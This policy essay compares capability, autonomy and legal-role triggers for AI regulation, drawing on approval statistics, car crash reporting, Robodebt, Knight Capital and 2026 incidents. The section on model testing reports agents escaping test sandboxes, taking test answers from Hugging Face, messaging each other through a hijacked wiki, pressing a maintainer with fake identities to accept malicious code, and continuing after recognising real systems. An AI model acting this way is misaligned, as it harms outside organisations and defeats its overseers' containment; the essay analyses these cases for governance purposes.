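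Anthropic was also testing a product it wanted people to adopt, called "auto mode", which replaces most requests for approval with a classifier that blocks risky actions. The classifier stopped 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their own mode, may choose differently for different work, and a model did the grading.

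Even so, the experiment is a hard problem for rules triggered by autonomy. A rule that applies when no person approves each action would cover the mode that stopped 89% of the dangerous commands and exempt the one that stopped 13.6%. Supporters could answer that a classifier and an agent from the same company may share blind spots. They could also argue that a human approver gives authorities someone to question afterwards, but that helps assign responsibility and doesn't make the action safer.

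### How people use permissions in practice

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. This doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because most requests are probably for routine commands. If 1% of requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. It is more revealing that about 62% of users had at some point turned the checks off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

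An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent act without any approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for users with 750 or more sessions. At the time, the program asked for approval of each action by default, so part of the rise may reflect people gradually changing the settings to suit their preferences.

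The same users also interrupted the agent more often. In the study, interruptions rose from about 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. This may be a better use of attention for reversible work, such as editing code with a saved copy, but stepping in afterward can't undo an action such as sending an email.

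In interviews and a survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely software practitioners monitored an agent depended on how risky the task seemed, how much they trusted the agent, how much time they had and how tired they were. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes. People may also check an agent too little if it rarely fails, because they have little reason to look.

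Some of that inattention is reasonable. If a better agent proposes a harmful action only 0.1% of the time, a reviewer who catches 5% of harmful actions lets through about 0.5 a day, compared with 2 a day for the attentive reviewer of the original agent. But that improvement comes from the agent's reliability, so a rule that credits the reviewer for it is mistaken. Better models may not make the reviewer's job easier, either. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

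Step-by-step approval also misses harm that no single step reveals. An agent might ask to open a customer list, then to copy a few columns into a spreadsheet, then to email the spreadsheet to a supplier. Each request looks ordinary, but together they leak personal data. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a record that shows the reviewer what the pending action would complete when combined with earlier actions. When the paper's monitor could block actions, it sharply reduced the number of unsafe effects.

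### A supervisor in name only

If a rule applies only to unsupervised systems, a company can avoid it by naming a supervisor. The firm with the 500-action agent could assign an employee to click "approve" for an hour a day. The agent would no longer count as autonomous, but four of its five harmful actions would still get through. Green criticises laws on "solely" automated decisions for the same reason.

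Naming a supervisor also shifts blame onto that person. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation". The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose the system were more responsible than the detectives who followed it.

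Cars are the largest example. In its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, sets different duties for SAE level 2 systems, where the driver must watch the road, and for the levels above. Companies named in the order must report certain crashes if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact.

| Crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, hospital treatment, an air bag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
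| Car towed away, with none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Car hits another vehicle, with minor damage only | No report | Monthly report |

Suppose a car steers itself into a barrier on an empty road and has to be towed, but nobody is hurt and the air bags don't inflate. The maker must report the crash to the regulator within five days if it says the driver may look away, but doesn't have to report it if it tells the driver to supervise at all times, even if the software made the same mistake in both cases.

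Companies had to report such tow-away crashes involving level 2 cars until June 2025. Consumer Reports criticised the change in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* and argued that the department should be strengthening the programme. NHTSA kept the order in its current form in a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), and said it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. It defended the broader duties for higher levels by arguing that those systems drive without a driver's involvement. Level 2 cars are still covered by narrower duties, because NHTSA rejected a request to drop them altogether, saying that level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations.

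The distinction makes sense if level 2 drivers watch the road, but a carmaker's advertising can discourage them from doing so. From May 2021 Tesla sold level 2 features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and its website said the system was designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", although the cars needed constant supervision. *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) records that in December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's finding that these names were misleading and broke state law. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the judge, who wrote of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

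Tesla had already renamed one product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then avoided a 30-day suspension of its licences by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing, according to *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). The same month, Tesla sued the DMV to overturn the false advertising ruling, heise online reports in *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. The news site ArcaMax adds that Tesla wants the right to use both names again.

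Tesla's customers have had less success than the state. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California buyers sue as a group over the self-driving claims (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*). The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

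None of these proceedings measured how well Tesla's drivers supervise, and the public crash records aren't enough to determine it. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal US crashes in which Tesla had reported one of the systems as engaged, which doesn't mean that the system caused the crash. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the description of what happened, which might include what the driver was doing. The records also omit how far each company's cars travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone.

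A vehicle with no controls has no driver to name as supervisor. In September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, which has no fixed steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) shows that the agency opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards.

### Fewer approvals and firmer limits

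Defenders of human approval can argue that these failures come from asking too often. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests for a single permission, but 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Users may reject a plan because it is unwanted rather than dangerous, so the 39% rate shows that they read plans, but doesn't show that they catch harm in them. Still, it suggests that users give approval requests more attention when the requests are rare and concern something they care about.

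Suppose the deployer of the 500-action agent requires approval only for the 50 riskiest actions, and these include 4 of the 5 harmful ones. A reviewer with time to be attentive catches 60% of those 4, so on average 2.6 of the 5 harmful actions get through, compared with 4 when a hurried reviewer checks all 500. The selection doesn't have to be very good, because the attentive reviewer does better as long as the 50 actions include more than a third of the harmful ones. But if the actions are sorted badly, no one reviews most of the harmful ones.

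Approval also works much better when there is time to check an action and a way to reverse it. A clerk can take ten minutes over a payment that isn't due until Friday, and can recover some payments afterwards, but a driver may have only a second or two to correct a car and can't undo a collision. This is a problem for rules triggered by autonomy, because they give a person's involvement the same weight in both cases.

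Other controls limit an agent without relying on a person to pay attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent's commands can't reach anything important. A sandbox is safe but takes work to maintain, because someone must configure each new capability.

A spending cap can reduce losses more than a reviewer can. If the 5 harmful actions are payments of $5,000 each, an attentive reviewer who misses 2 a day allows a daily loss of $10,000. With a cap of $100 per payment and no reviewer, the daily loss is at most $500. An agent could get around that cap by splitting a $5,000 payment into fifty payments of $100, so the deployer also needs a daily limit. An undo function reduces the loss further, but only for actions that someone notices in time.

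But limits help only if someone commits to them. Another group in Yan's experiment set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Given the options "allow", "ask" and "never", they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The assistant therefore still asked them about most decisions, and they approved 67% of the overreach it asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Overall, they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach. Yan recruited some of this group separately, and the experiment can't show why they approved so much, but it does show that offering people controls isn't enough. The group also felt no less in control than the others, so user satisfaction would be poor evidence that the controls work.

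### Requiring proof that oversight works

A legislature could keep human approval as a safeguard but count it only where the deployer shows that it works. Green proposes something similar for government. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and publish evidence that people can oversee it. Developers would test the arrangement first on ordinary people and then on the officials who would use it, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. The agency would also have to keep monitoring after adoption, because behaviour changes over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back to their earlier habits.

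Anthropic's experiment suggests a practical way to test the people who review agents' actions. A deployer could mix harmless imitations of dangerous actions into a reviewer's normal work and count how many the reviewer stops. If the reviewer stops 60 of 100, the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%, which is precise enough to tell whether the reviewer is paying attention or rubber-stamping. The deployer would also have to count how many good actions the reviewer refuses, because someone who rejected everything would stop every imitation. A rule triggered by autonomy could then treat a system as supervised only if its reviewer's catch rate was above a set level, so a deployer could no longer avoid the rule by naming an inattentive employee as the reviewer.

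This is harder for decisions about people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets out a way to specify oversight and applies it to software that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. The firm writes down the task, the system's level of autonomy and the risks, in this case that the software underrates some applicants. But a firm can't easily plant a wrong score to test an overseer when nobody knows the right one. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that what counts as a fair result in hiring depends on context and judges' intuition, which makes it difficult to prove that software unduly influenced an overseer.

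A firm can test whether the software sways its recruiters by having them rate some applicants before they see the software's score. If the recruiters then almost always change their ratings to match the score, the firm would have trouble claiming that a human makes the decision. Green notes that asking people for a preliminary decision can also improve their final one.

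## How each trigger would have handled actual harms

Test scores and reviewers' catch rates are only indirect evidence about a trigger. Past events allow a more direct check, because we can ask whether each trigger would have covered the system involved and whether the resulting duty would have prevented the damage. Four events make a useful comparison because the systems differed so much in ability, supervision and legal setting:

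- **Robodebt:** from 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used simple arithmetic to claim debts from hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients.
- **Knight Capital:** in 2012 a faulty program at an American trading firm flooded the stock market with orders.
- **Models under test:** in 2026 several leading AI models got into the systems of real organisations while their developers or a government institute were testing them.
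- **Credential theft:** in 2026 a criminal used an AI coding chatbot to steal thousands of login credentials.

The table is based on hypothetical laws, one for each trigger, rather than existing statutes. "Covered" means the rule would have applied before the harm.

| Event | Capability | Autonomy | Legal role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Not covered | Arguable, and a reviewer might have changed nothing | Covered, but appeals alone would not have stopped it |
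| Knight Capital | Not covered | Covered, and an automatic limit would have stopped most of the orders | Covered by a suitable rule, which the firm broke |
| Models under test | Covered if the rule applies before release, but a duty to test would not have helped | Arguable, though limits and live monitoring would have helped | Arguable at best, and of little help |
| Credential theft | Arguable, and depends on the model | Arguable, and approval would only have slowed the thief | Not covered |

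### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

Robodebt compared the income people had reported with their tax records. Its main method, income averaging, spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year (The New Daily, 2023). This assumed that people on benefits had stable earnings all year, which is often untrue of students and casual workers, as an expert who reported to the later public inquiry explains in The Conversation.

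Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. The tax office records an income of A$13,000. Averaging turns this into A$500 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the student seems to have hidden A$500 a fortnight while on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rule), the program calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 over 13 fortnights, even though the student owes nothing.

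According to Mortgage Business, Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, or about A$2,000 each, and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023).

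A capability trigger would not have covered the scheme. Nobody trained the formula, so it used no training compute, and it could only divide and subtract.

A legal-role trigger would have covered the program, because it decided what people owed the state, though this would have depended on the trigger's wording. Annex III of the EU AI Act covers benefit decisions only if the software counts as AI, which a formula like this one doesn't, while Colorado's 2026 Act can cover a formula.

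It is less clear that the usual duties would have helped. Recipients could already appeal, but a successful appeal cancelled only that person's debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals struck down income averaging in numerous cases while the scheme carried on. Other people never replied to the letters because of disability, distress or disadvantage. The summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme says that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government kept averaging incomes until November 2019.

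A duty that applied before launch might have done more. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, recounts that the Department of Social Services warned in January and February 2015 that the plan needed a change in the law. The commission later found that the proposal put to Cabinet was misleading. The government already had the warning, so requiring the department to assess its own scheme could have failed in the same way. An outside body could have compared averaged incomes with payslips for a few hundred recipients and published the result.

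The autonomy trigger is harder to apply. If no official looked at an individual debt before the letter went out, the program was acting without approval. The department could reply that officials had approved the method and that recipients could correct the figures. That reply is weak, because approving a formula isn't the same as approving each debt. But requiring an official to approve each debt might not have helped. An official told to average incomes would have confirmed the student's A$2,600. Review would have worked only if the official had to check what the student earned in each fortnight.

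The childcare-benefits scandal that led the Dutch government to resign in 2021 resembles Robodebt. The tax authority's discriminatory fraud-scoring system did not need advanced capabilities, and a legal-role trigger would have covered it. An autonomy trigger fits less well to the extent that officials, rather than the software, decided how to act on high scores.

### Knight Capital

In late July 2012 Knight Capital, a large American broker, incorrectly installed new code in the program that sent its orders to the stock market. The new code set off an old, defective function that Knight had left in the program, and the program could no longer tell when it had filled an order. On 1 August, the SEC (2013) found, the program sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight traded more than 397 million shares. According to the SEC's order, quoted by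 Courthouse News, the firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

A capability trigger would have missed this program too. The program followed fixed rules, and its speed and access to the market caused the harm.

An autonomy trigger would have covered Knight's trading program, because nobody approved its orders. But a duty to have a person confirm every order would in effect have banned this kind of trading, since the program sent almost 1,500 orders a second. An automatic limit would have worked much better. If Knight had set the program to stop after 100 outgoing orders for each customer order, it would have stopped at 21,200 orders, after about 14 seconds at its average rate. The trigger would also have covered thousands of trading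 programs that never went wrong, but a limit they never reach would be little burden to their owners.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers and dealers with access to the market to have controls reasonably designed to limit risks, including those from automated systems. The duty applies because the program handled customers' orders for a broker, however simple the software is. The rule is arguably not strictly a legal-role trigger, since it regulates the firm rather than the program.

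Knight therefore had a suitable duty before the harm, and broke it. The SEC found that the firm lacked an adequate control to compare the orders leaving the program with those entering it, and had not connected the account that received the trades to its overall financial limits. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the program and identified an error. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them that day.

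Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of the $460 million it had already lost to the error. The risk of such a loss already gave the firm a strong reason to install the missing controls, so a larger fine might not have changed much. An inspection before August might have made more difference, because an inspector could have asked to see the limits work. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, an account of the case by the law firm WilmerHale, advises brokers to have controls that halt a system when it starts behaving abnormally.

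### Models that reached real systems during tests

The best-known of the 2026 incidents is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) says its models were taking a test of hacking ability in an environment with no direct internet access when they broke out, reached Hugging Face's production systems and took the answers to the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release.

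Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model got into the systems of three real organisations. A later review by Anthropic counts four incidents. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the same outside firm, Irregular, ran the tests in which Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's models reached real systems.

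The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different kind of incident in July. Its *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 test runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

| Who ran or ordered the test | What the models reached | Internet access | Reported harm |
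|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and accounts on other services | Blocked, but the models broke out | Hugging Face's systems compromised |
| Anthropic | Three organisations in the first review | Open by mistake | In the worst case, login details taken and access gained to several hundred rows of data |
| Google | Three companies | Open by mistake | None, according to Google |
| AISI | People and projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code | Open on purpose | None found |

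A capability trigger would have picked out these models if it applied before release. The case for this trigger is strongest at OpenAI, whose models needed a previously unknown software flaw to get out. It is weaker elsewhere. Anthropic says its models used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, so a less able model might have done some of the same damage.

The duty matters more here than the trigger. Many capability rules require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, and these models did their damage during such tests. More testing alone would have created more chances for damage. A duty to contain models during tests would have helped, but if it bound only developers, it would not have covered AISI, which is part of the British government and doesn't build the models.

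In the United States too, a model can be subject to a law that doesn't require anyone to report what the model did. California's SB 53 covers models still in training and requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But OpenAI's agents were found to have taken over a disused German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. In response, Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover events like these.

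The agents in the tests were autonomous in the relevant sense, because people set their tasks and nobody approved their individual actions. But many autonomy rules, such as Britain's rules on self-driving cars, apply only when someone puts a system to use, and a laboratory could argue that a test isn't use and so isn't covered.

If such a rule had applied, duties to monitor and limit the agents would have helped. AISI stopped its test within an hour of a security alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier and nobody was monitoring the runs in real time. Anthropic's incidents went back to April, but the company didn't find them until late July. The two affected organisations it had been able to reach hadn't noticed anything. But limits also need to match the model's ability. OpenAI had already cut off direct internet access, which would have contained a weaker model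 but didn't contain this one.

A rule based on autonomy alone would have treated Anthropic's Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol alike, because they had similar permissions. But AISI found unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21%) and one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3%). The runs weren't a controlled comparison, and some contained mistakes that made the task seem impossible by legitimate means.

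A legal-role trigger would hardly have applied. The models had no customer and made no decisions about anyone. Some did open accounts with online services, so a lawyer could argue that they accepted those services' terms and formed contracts. GitHub confirmed that some of the activity at AISI broke its terms, but contract law would have helped GitHub only to identify who had broken them.

The incidents were also hard to classify afterwards. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said it did not consider Gemini's behaviour misalignment because the model mistook real companies for authorised targets and stopped once it learned they were real. Anthropic also blames the setup more than the models, which had been told they had no internet access. But the oldest of those models, Opus 4.7, carried on in all four of its runs after recognising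 that the system was real. A rule that covered only misaligned models would have left each developer to decide whether the rule applied.

### Does the AI Act reach models still in testing?

The EU's rules for the most capable models come closest to a capability trigger backed by strong powers, but lawyers disagree about whether they covered these tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the European Commission's view that they can. The Commission said developers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, counters that the Act is "product legislation" built around ideas such as "placing on the market", and that there is no clear consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to a model still in testing.

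Part of the disagreement disappears if we separate two questions, as *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) does: what a developer must do before release if the Act covers its model, and whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company. The Commission's answer fits the first question well, because Article 55 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models require developers to manage risks during development too. These requirements could cover the testing of a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released. But the Commission's answer doesn't settle whether the Act covers the research prototype.

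Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI safety, sets out an argument for covering models that a developer uses only in-house:

1. The Act applies to a developer that puts an AI system into service, and this includes supplying the system for the developer's own use in the EU.
2. To use a general-purpose model in-house, a developer usually builds it into a system with tools and permissions.
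3. Under recital 97, a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has placed the model on the market.
4. So the duties for models apply, even if no outsider ever uses the model.

The argument has weak points. For general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market, not putting into service. A recital can help interpret an article but can't override it. The same recital also exempts models used only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The words "in the Union" also make the argument harder to apply when an American company uses a model only in California.

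A further problem is that the Act excludes early research and testing under Article 2(8). Pistillo accepts that this exclusion arguably covers work done before internal deployment. OpenAI's prototype attacked Hugging Face during a test. Pistillo's broad reading of the Act might cover the prototype if employees had already been using it for their ordinary work, but probably not if they had only tested it. Pistillo wrote before the incidents, but Andrš (2026) argued after them, in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, that companies can't assume a model is outside the Act just because it stays in-house.

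The Commission's powers also have limits in practice. Its AI Office could enforce the rules on general-purpose models only from 2 August 2026, after the tests at all four organisations. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission can now restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but taking a model off the market has no effect on a company that never released it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also say it has shut one model down and moved to another.

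A duty to report incidents could help other laboratories even after the damage is done. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before going public, according to Euronext. But Soares also reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an earlier escape, in May, involving the software repository RubyGems. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that the code of practice allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI did report the wiki incident, though the Commission would not say when. The agents had made about 18,000 posts over two months before outside researchers found them, and a reporting deadline doesn't help much if the developer doesn't know that anything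 has happened.

### A thief with an AI coding chatbot

In September 2026 Google reported that a thief, apparently after money, had broken into an organisation's cloud systems. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes how the thief then combined a coding chatbot with written instructions to make a team of agents, which stole thousands of login credentials in under six hours. A person chose the purpose and wrote the plan, but the agents did some of the work, such as fixing problems along the way, without an operator.

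A capability trigger would have covered the chatbot only if the model behind it was above the threshold, which outsiders often can't check. When Google reported in May that criminals had used AI to build an exploit for an unknown software flaw, it named neither the criminals nor the model, according to eWeek's *Google Reports First AI-Built Zero-Day Exploit as Cyber Model Fears Grow*.

It is also unclear how much the model's ability mattered. The thief already had access before the agents started, and patient criminals stole credentials long before language models existed. The agents may mainly have saved the thief time. If so, a developer's duty to refuse such requests and watch for suspicious customers would have slowed the theft and perhaps exposed the thief. That duty would not have helped if the thief had downloaded the model and run it privately.

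It is debatable whether the autonomy trigger would have applied, because a person directed the theft while agents carried out much of it. If a rule had required the user to approve each step, the thief could have approved them all, but this would have slowed the theft. If the agents stole 5,000 credentials and the thief spent eight seconds approving each one, the approvals would have taken about 11 hours. That would have given defenders longer to notice, unless the thief wrote a script to approve the steps automatically.

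A legal-role trigger wouldn't have applied, because the agents made no decision about a person's rights and had no contract with the victims. A duty of loyalty to the user would even have favoured the thief, who was the user. Criminal law covers the thief whatever tool they used, but catching them is hard.

### What incident databases can show

Four hand-picked events can't show which kinds of system cause the most harm. Incident databases hold many more cases, but their entries are hard to compare. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects both incidents, in which harm occurred, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. One entry, *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025), describes a postponed release and no harm. Robodebt, with more than 400,000 people in debt, would also be one entry if a database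 counted by event. Anyone who counted entries without weighting them would treat the two as equal.

The labels are also a poor guide to which trigger would have worked. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, attributes the break-ins to a malfunction caused by badly configured test environments. That is reasonable, but the break-ins also involved capable models acting without approval. To compare triggers, a researcher would need three facts that a news story seldom gives together: each system's test scores, how many of its actions a person approved, and what legal function it served.

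Reporting bias is a bigger problem. Suppose that in one year software wrongly refuses 1,000 people a benefit and helps criminals commit 4,000 thefts. If journalists report 10% of the refusals and 1% of the thefts, a database built from news stories will contain 100 refusals and 40 thefts. Refusals will make up 71% of the entries but only 20% of the harms. Someone who trusted the count would conclude that legal role is the better trigger, even though refusals outnumber thefts in the database only because people were more likely to notice and complain about them.

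One incident report can lead to others. In 2026, Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and found incidents dating back to April. Google's incidents happened in May and became public in September. A chart of incidents by publication date would show a sudden rise that summer, but part of that rise came from companies searching old records. Nobody knows how many similar incidents remain in the records of companies that haven't searched.

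### Why past events can't settle the dispute over catastrophe

Capability triggers miss Robodebt and Knight Capital altogether. Supporters of these triggers mainly want to prevent engineered epidemics and attacks on national infrastructure, and none of the four events resembled those. A rule against such harms can be worth having even if it would have prevented no harm so far.

Suppose that very able models create a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $2 trillion. The average yearly cost is $2 billion, more than four times Knight Capital's loss. If the chance is instead one in a million, the average yearly cost is $2 million, and an expensive rule would be hard to justify. Ten years without a disaster would hardly help us choose between the two estimates, because the chance of this is 99% under the first and 99.999% under the second.

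The record also concerns older and weaker models. If danger rises gradually with ability, experience with today's models is some evidence about future ones, and people who expect this will want to see more serious harm from current models before they accept costly rules. But a model may become dangerous only once it can complete every step of an attack. Years of harmless failures could then come just before the first success, so people who expect such a threshold will give the past little weight.

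Near misses provide some evidence about which position is right. AISI says that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. Supporters of capability triggers can point to the agent's persistence and expect a more able one to succeed. Sceptics can point out that a maintainer refused the code, that AISI had switched off the models' usual safeguards, and that it found no resulting harm. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions. Repeating the scenario with newer models and with the safeguards on would test both views, as long as the testers keep the agents away from real people this time.

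## Combining triggers, or regulating the developer instead

No single trigger clearly covered all four of Robodebt, Knight Capital, the models under test and the credential theft. Some lawmakers therefore use several triggers together. Other people would regulate the companies that build the most powerful AI systems instead of sorting the systems themselves.

The EU AI Act already mixes triggers within single provisions. When the European Commission considers designating a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, officials must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII:

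- the number of parameters
- the size or quality of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, which officials presume to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

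Annex XIII lists autonomy as something evaluators measure, so it mostly means how well a model can work alone, not whether anyone lets it. The last two criteria measure how many people a fault could reach. The list doesn't include legal role, so a model that 12,000 businesses use to write advertisements has the same reach as one that they use to reject job applicants.

Under Article 7, the Commission may add a use to Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, only if it falls within one of the annex's eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. To judge the risk, the Commission weighs factors including how autonomously the system acts, whether a person can override it, whether people can opt out, and how easily the result can be reversed. Autonomy can therefore help to make a use high-risk, but only in an area that legislators have already chosen. An agent that spends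 a household's money in ordinary shops lies outside all eight areas, so the Commission could not add that use even if nobody supervised the agent.

### Joining triggers with "and" or "or"

If a legislature joins two triggers with "and", the rule covers only systems that meet both conditions, whereas with "or" it covers any system that meets at least one. Suppose again that 10 of the 100 AI systems in a market are harmful. A capability trigger covers 20 systems, 6 of them harmful, and a legal-role trigger covers 30, 7 of them harmful. Eight systems, 4 of them harmful, meet both conditions.

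| Trigger | Systems covered | Harmful systems missed | Harmless systems covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability alone | 20 | 4 | 14 |
| Legal role alone | 30 | 3 | 23 |
| Capability and legal role | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Capability or legal role | 42 | 1 | 33 |

A rule that applies only when a system meets every trigger ("and") covers fewer harmless systems than one that applies when it meets any trigger ("or"), but it also misses more harmful ones. In this market, switching from "and" to "or" brings in 5 more harmful systems and 29 more harmless ones, which is worthwhile if missing one harmful system is worse than burdening about six harmless ones. The switch therefore makes sense for duties that cost little, such as telling people that a program scored them, but not for expensive ones, such as outside audits.

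An "and" rule is also easier to avoid than an "or" rule, because a firm only has to escape one of its conditions. Article 22 of the GDPR, for example, applies only if a decision is solely automated and has a serious effect on someone. A bank can't make a loan refusal less serious, but it can have a clerk help make the decision so that it's no longer solely automated. An "or" rule would still apply, because the refusal would still have a serious effect.

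Annex XIII uses neither word. Officials weigh all the criteria together, so a developer can't avoid designation by staying just below one threshold. But the developer also can't calculate in advance whether its model will qualify. This is a milder form of the problem with Montana's speed rule, because a developer designated this way takes on the duties only after the Commission has decided.

### Separate layers for separate harms

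A legislature can also keep its triggers separate and attach different duties to each. Maldonado defends this approach in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Frontier laws, which cover the most capable models, are meant to prevent mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, while discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data depend on how people use a system. Maldonado would therefore reserve frontier laws for catastrophic harms and leave the others to laws such as Colorado's, with cross-references where the two overlap. Otherwise, lawmakers worried about biased hiring may keep adding duties to frontier laws until those laws cover ordinary software.

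Layers differ from an "or" rule because each trigger brings only its own duties. In the market of 100 systems, 42 meet at least one condition. If an "or" rule applied both the frontier duties and the duties on decisions to all 42, developers and deployers would have to meet 84 sets of duties. With separate layers, they would have to meet 20 sets of frontier duties and 30 sets of duties on decisions, or 50 in all. The layers miss the same single harmful system as the "or" rule, but they could also give a harmful system the wrong duties. A hiring program might be covered only as a frontier model and have to be tested for biological weapons risks but not for bias.

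One objection to combining triggers is that it duplicates work. The company that trained a model, the company that built a product on it and the employer that uses it may each have to write a risk assessment about the same weakness. If the weakness exposes job applicants' files, the three may have to report the breach to different authorities by different deadlines. Legislators can reduce this duplication by letting one document satisfy several laws, but an assessment of whether a model could help build a weapon can't replace an assessment of whether it rejects older applicants.

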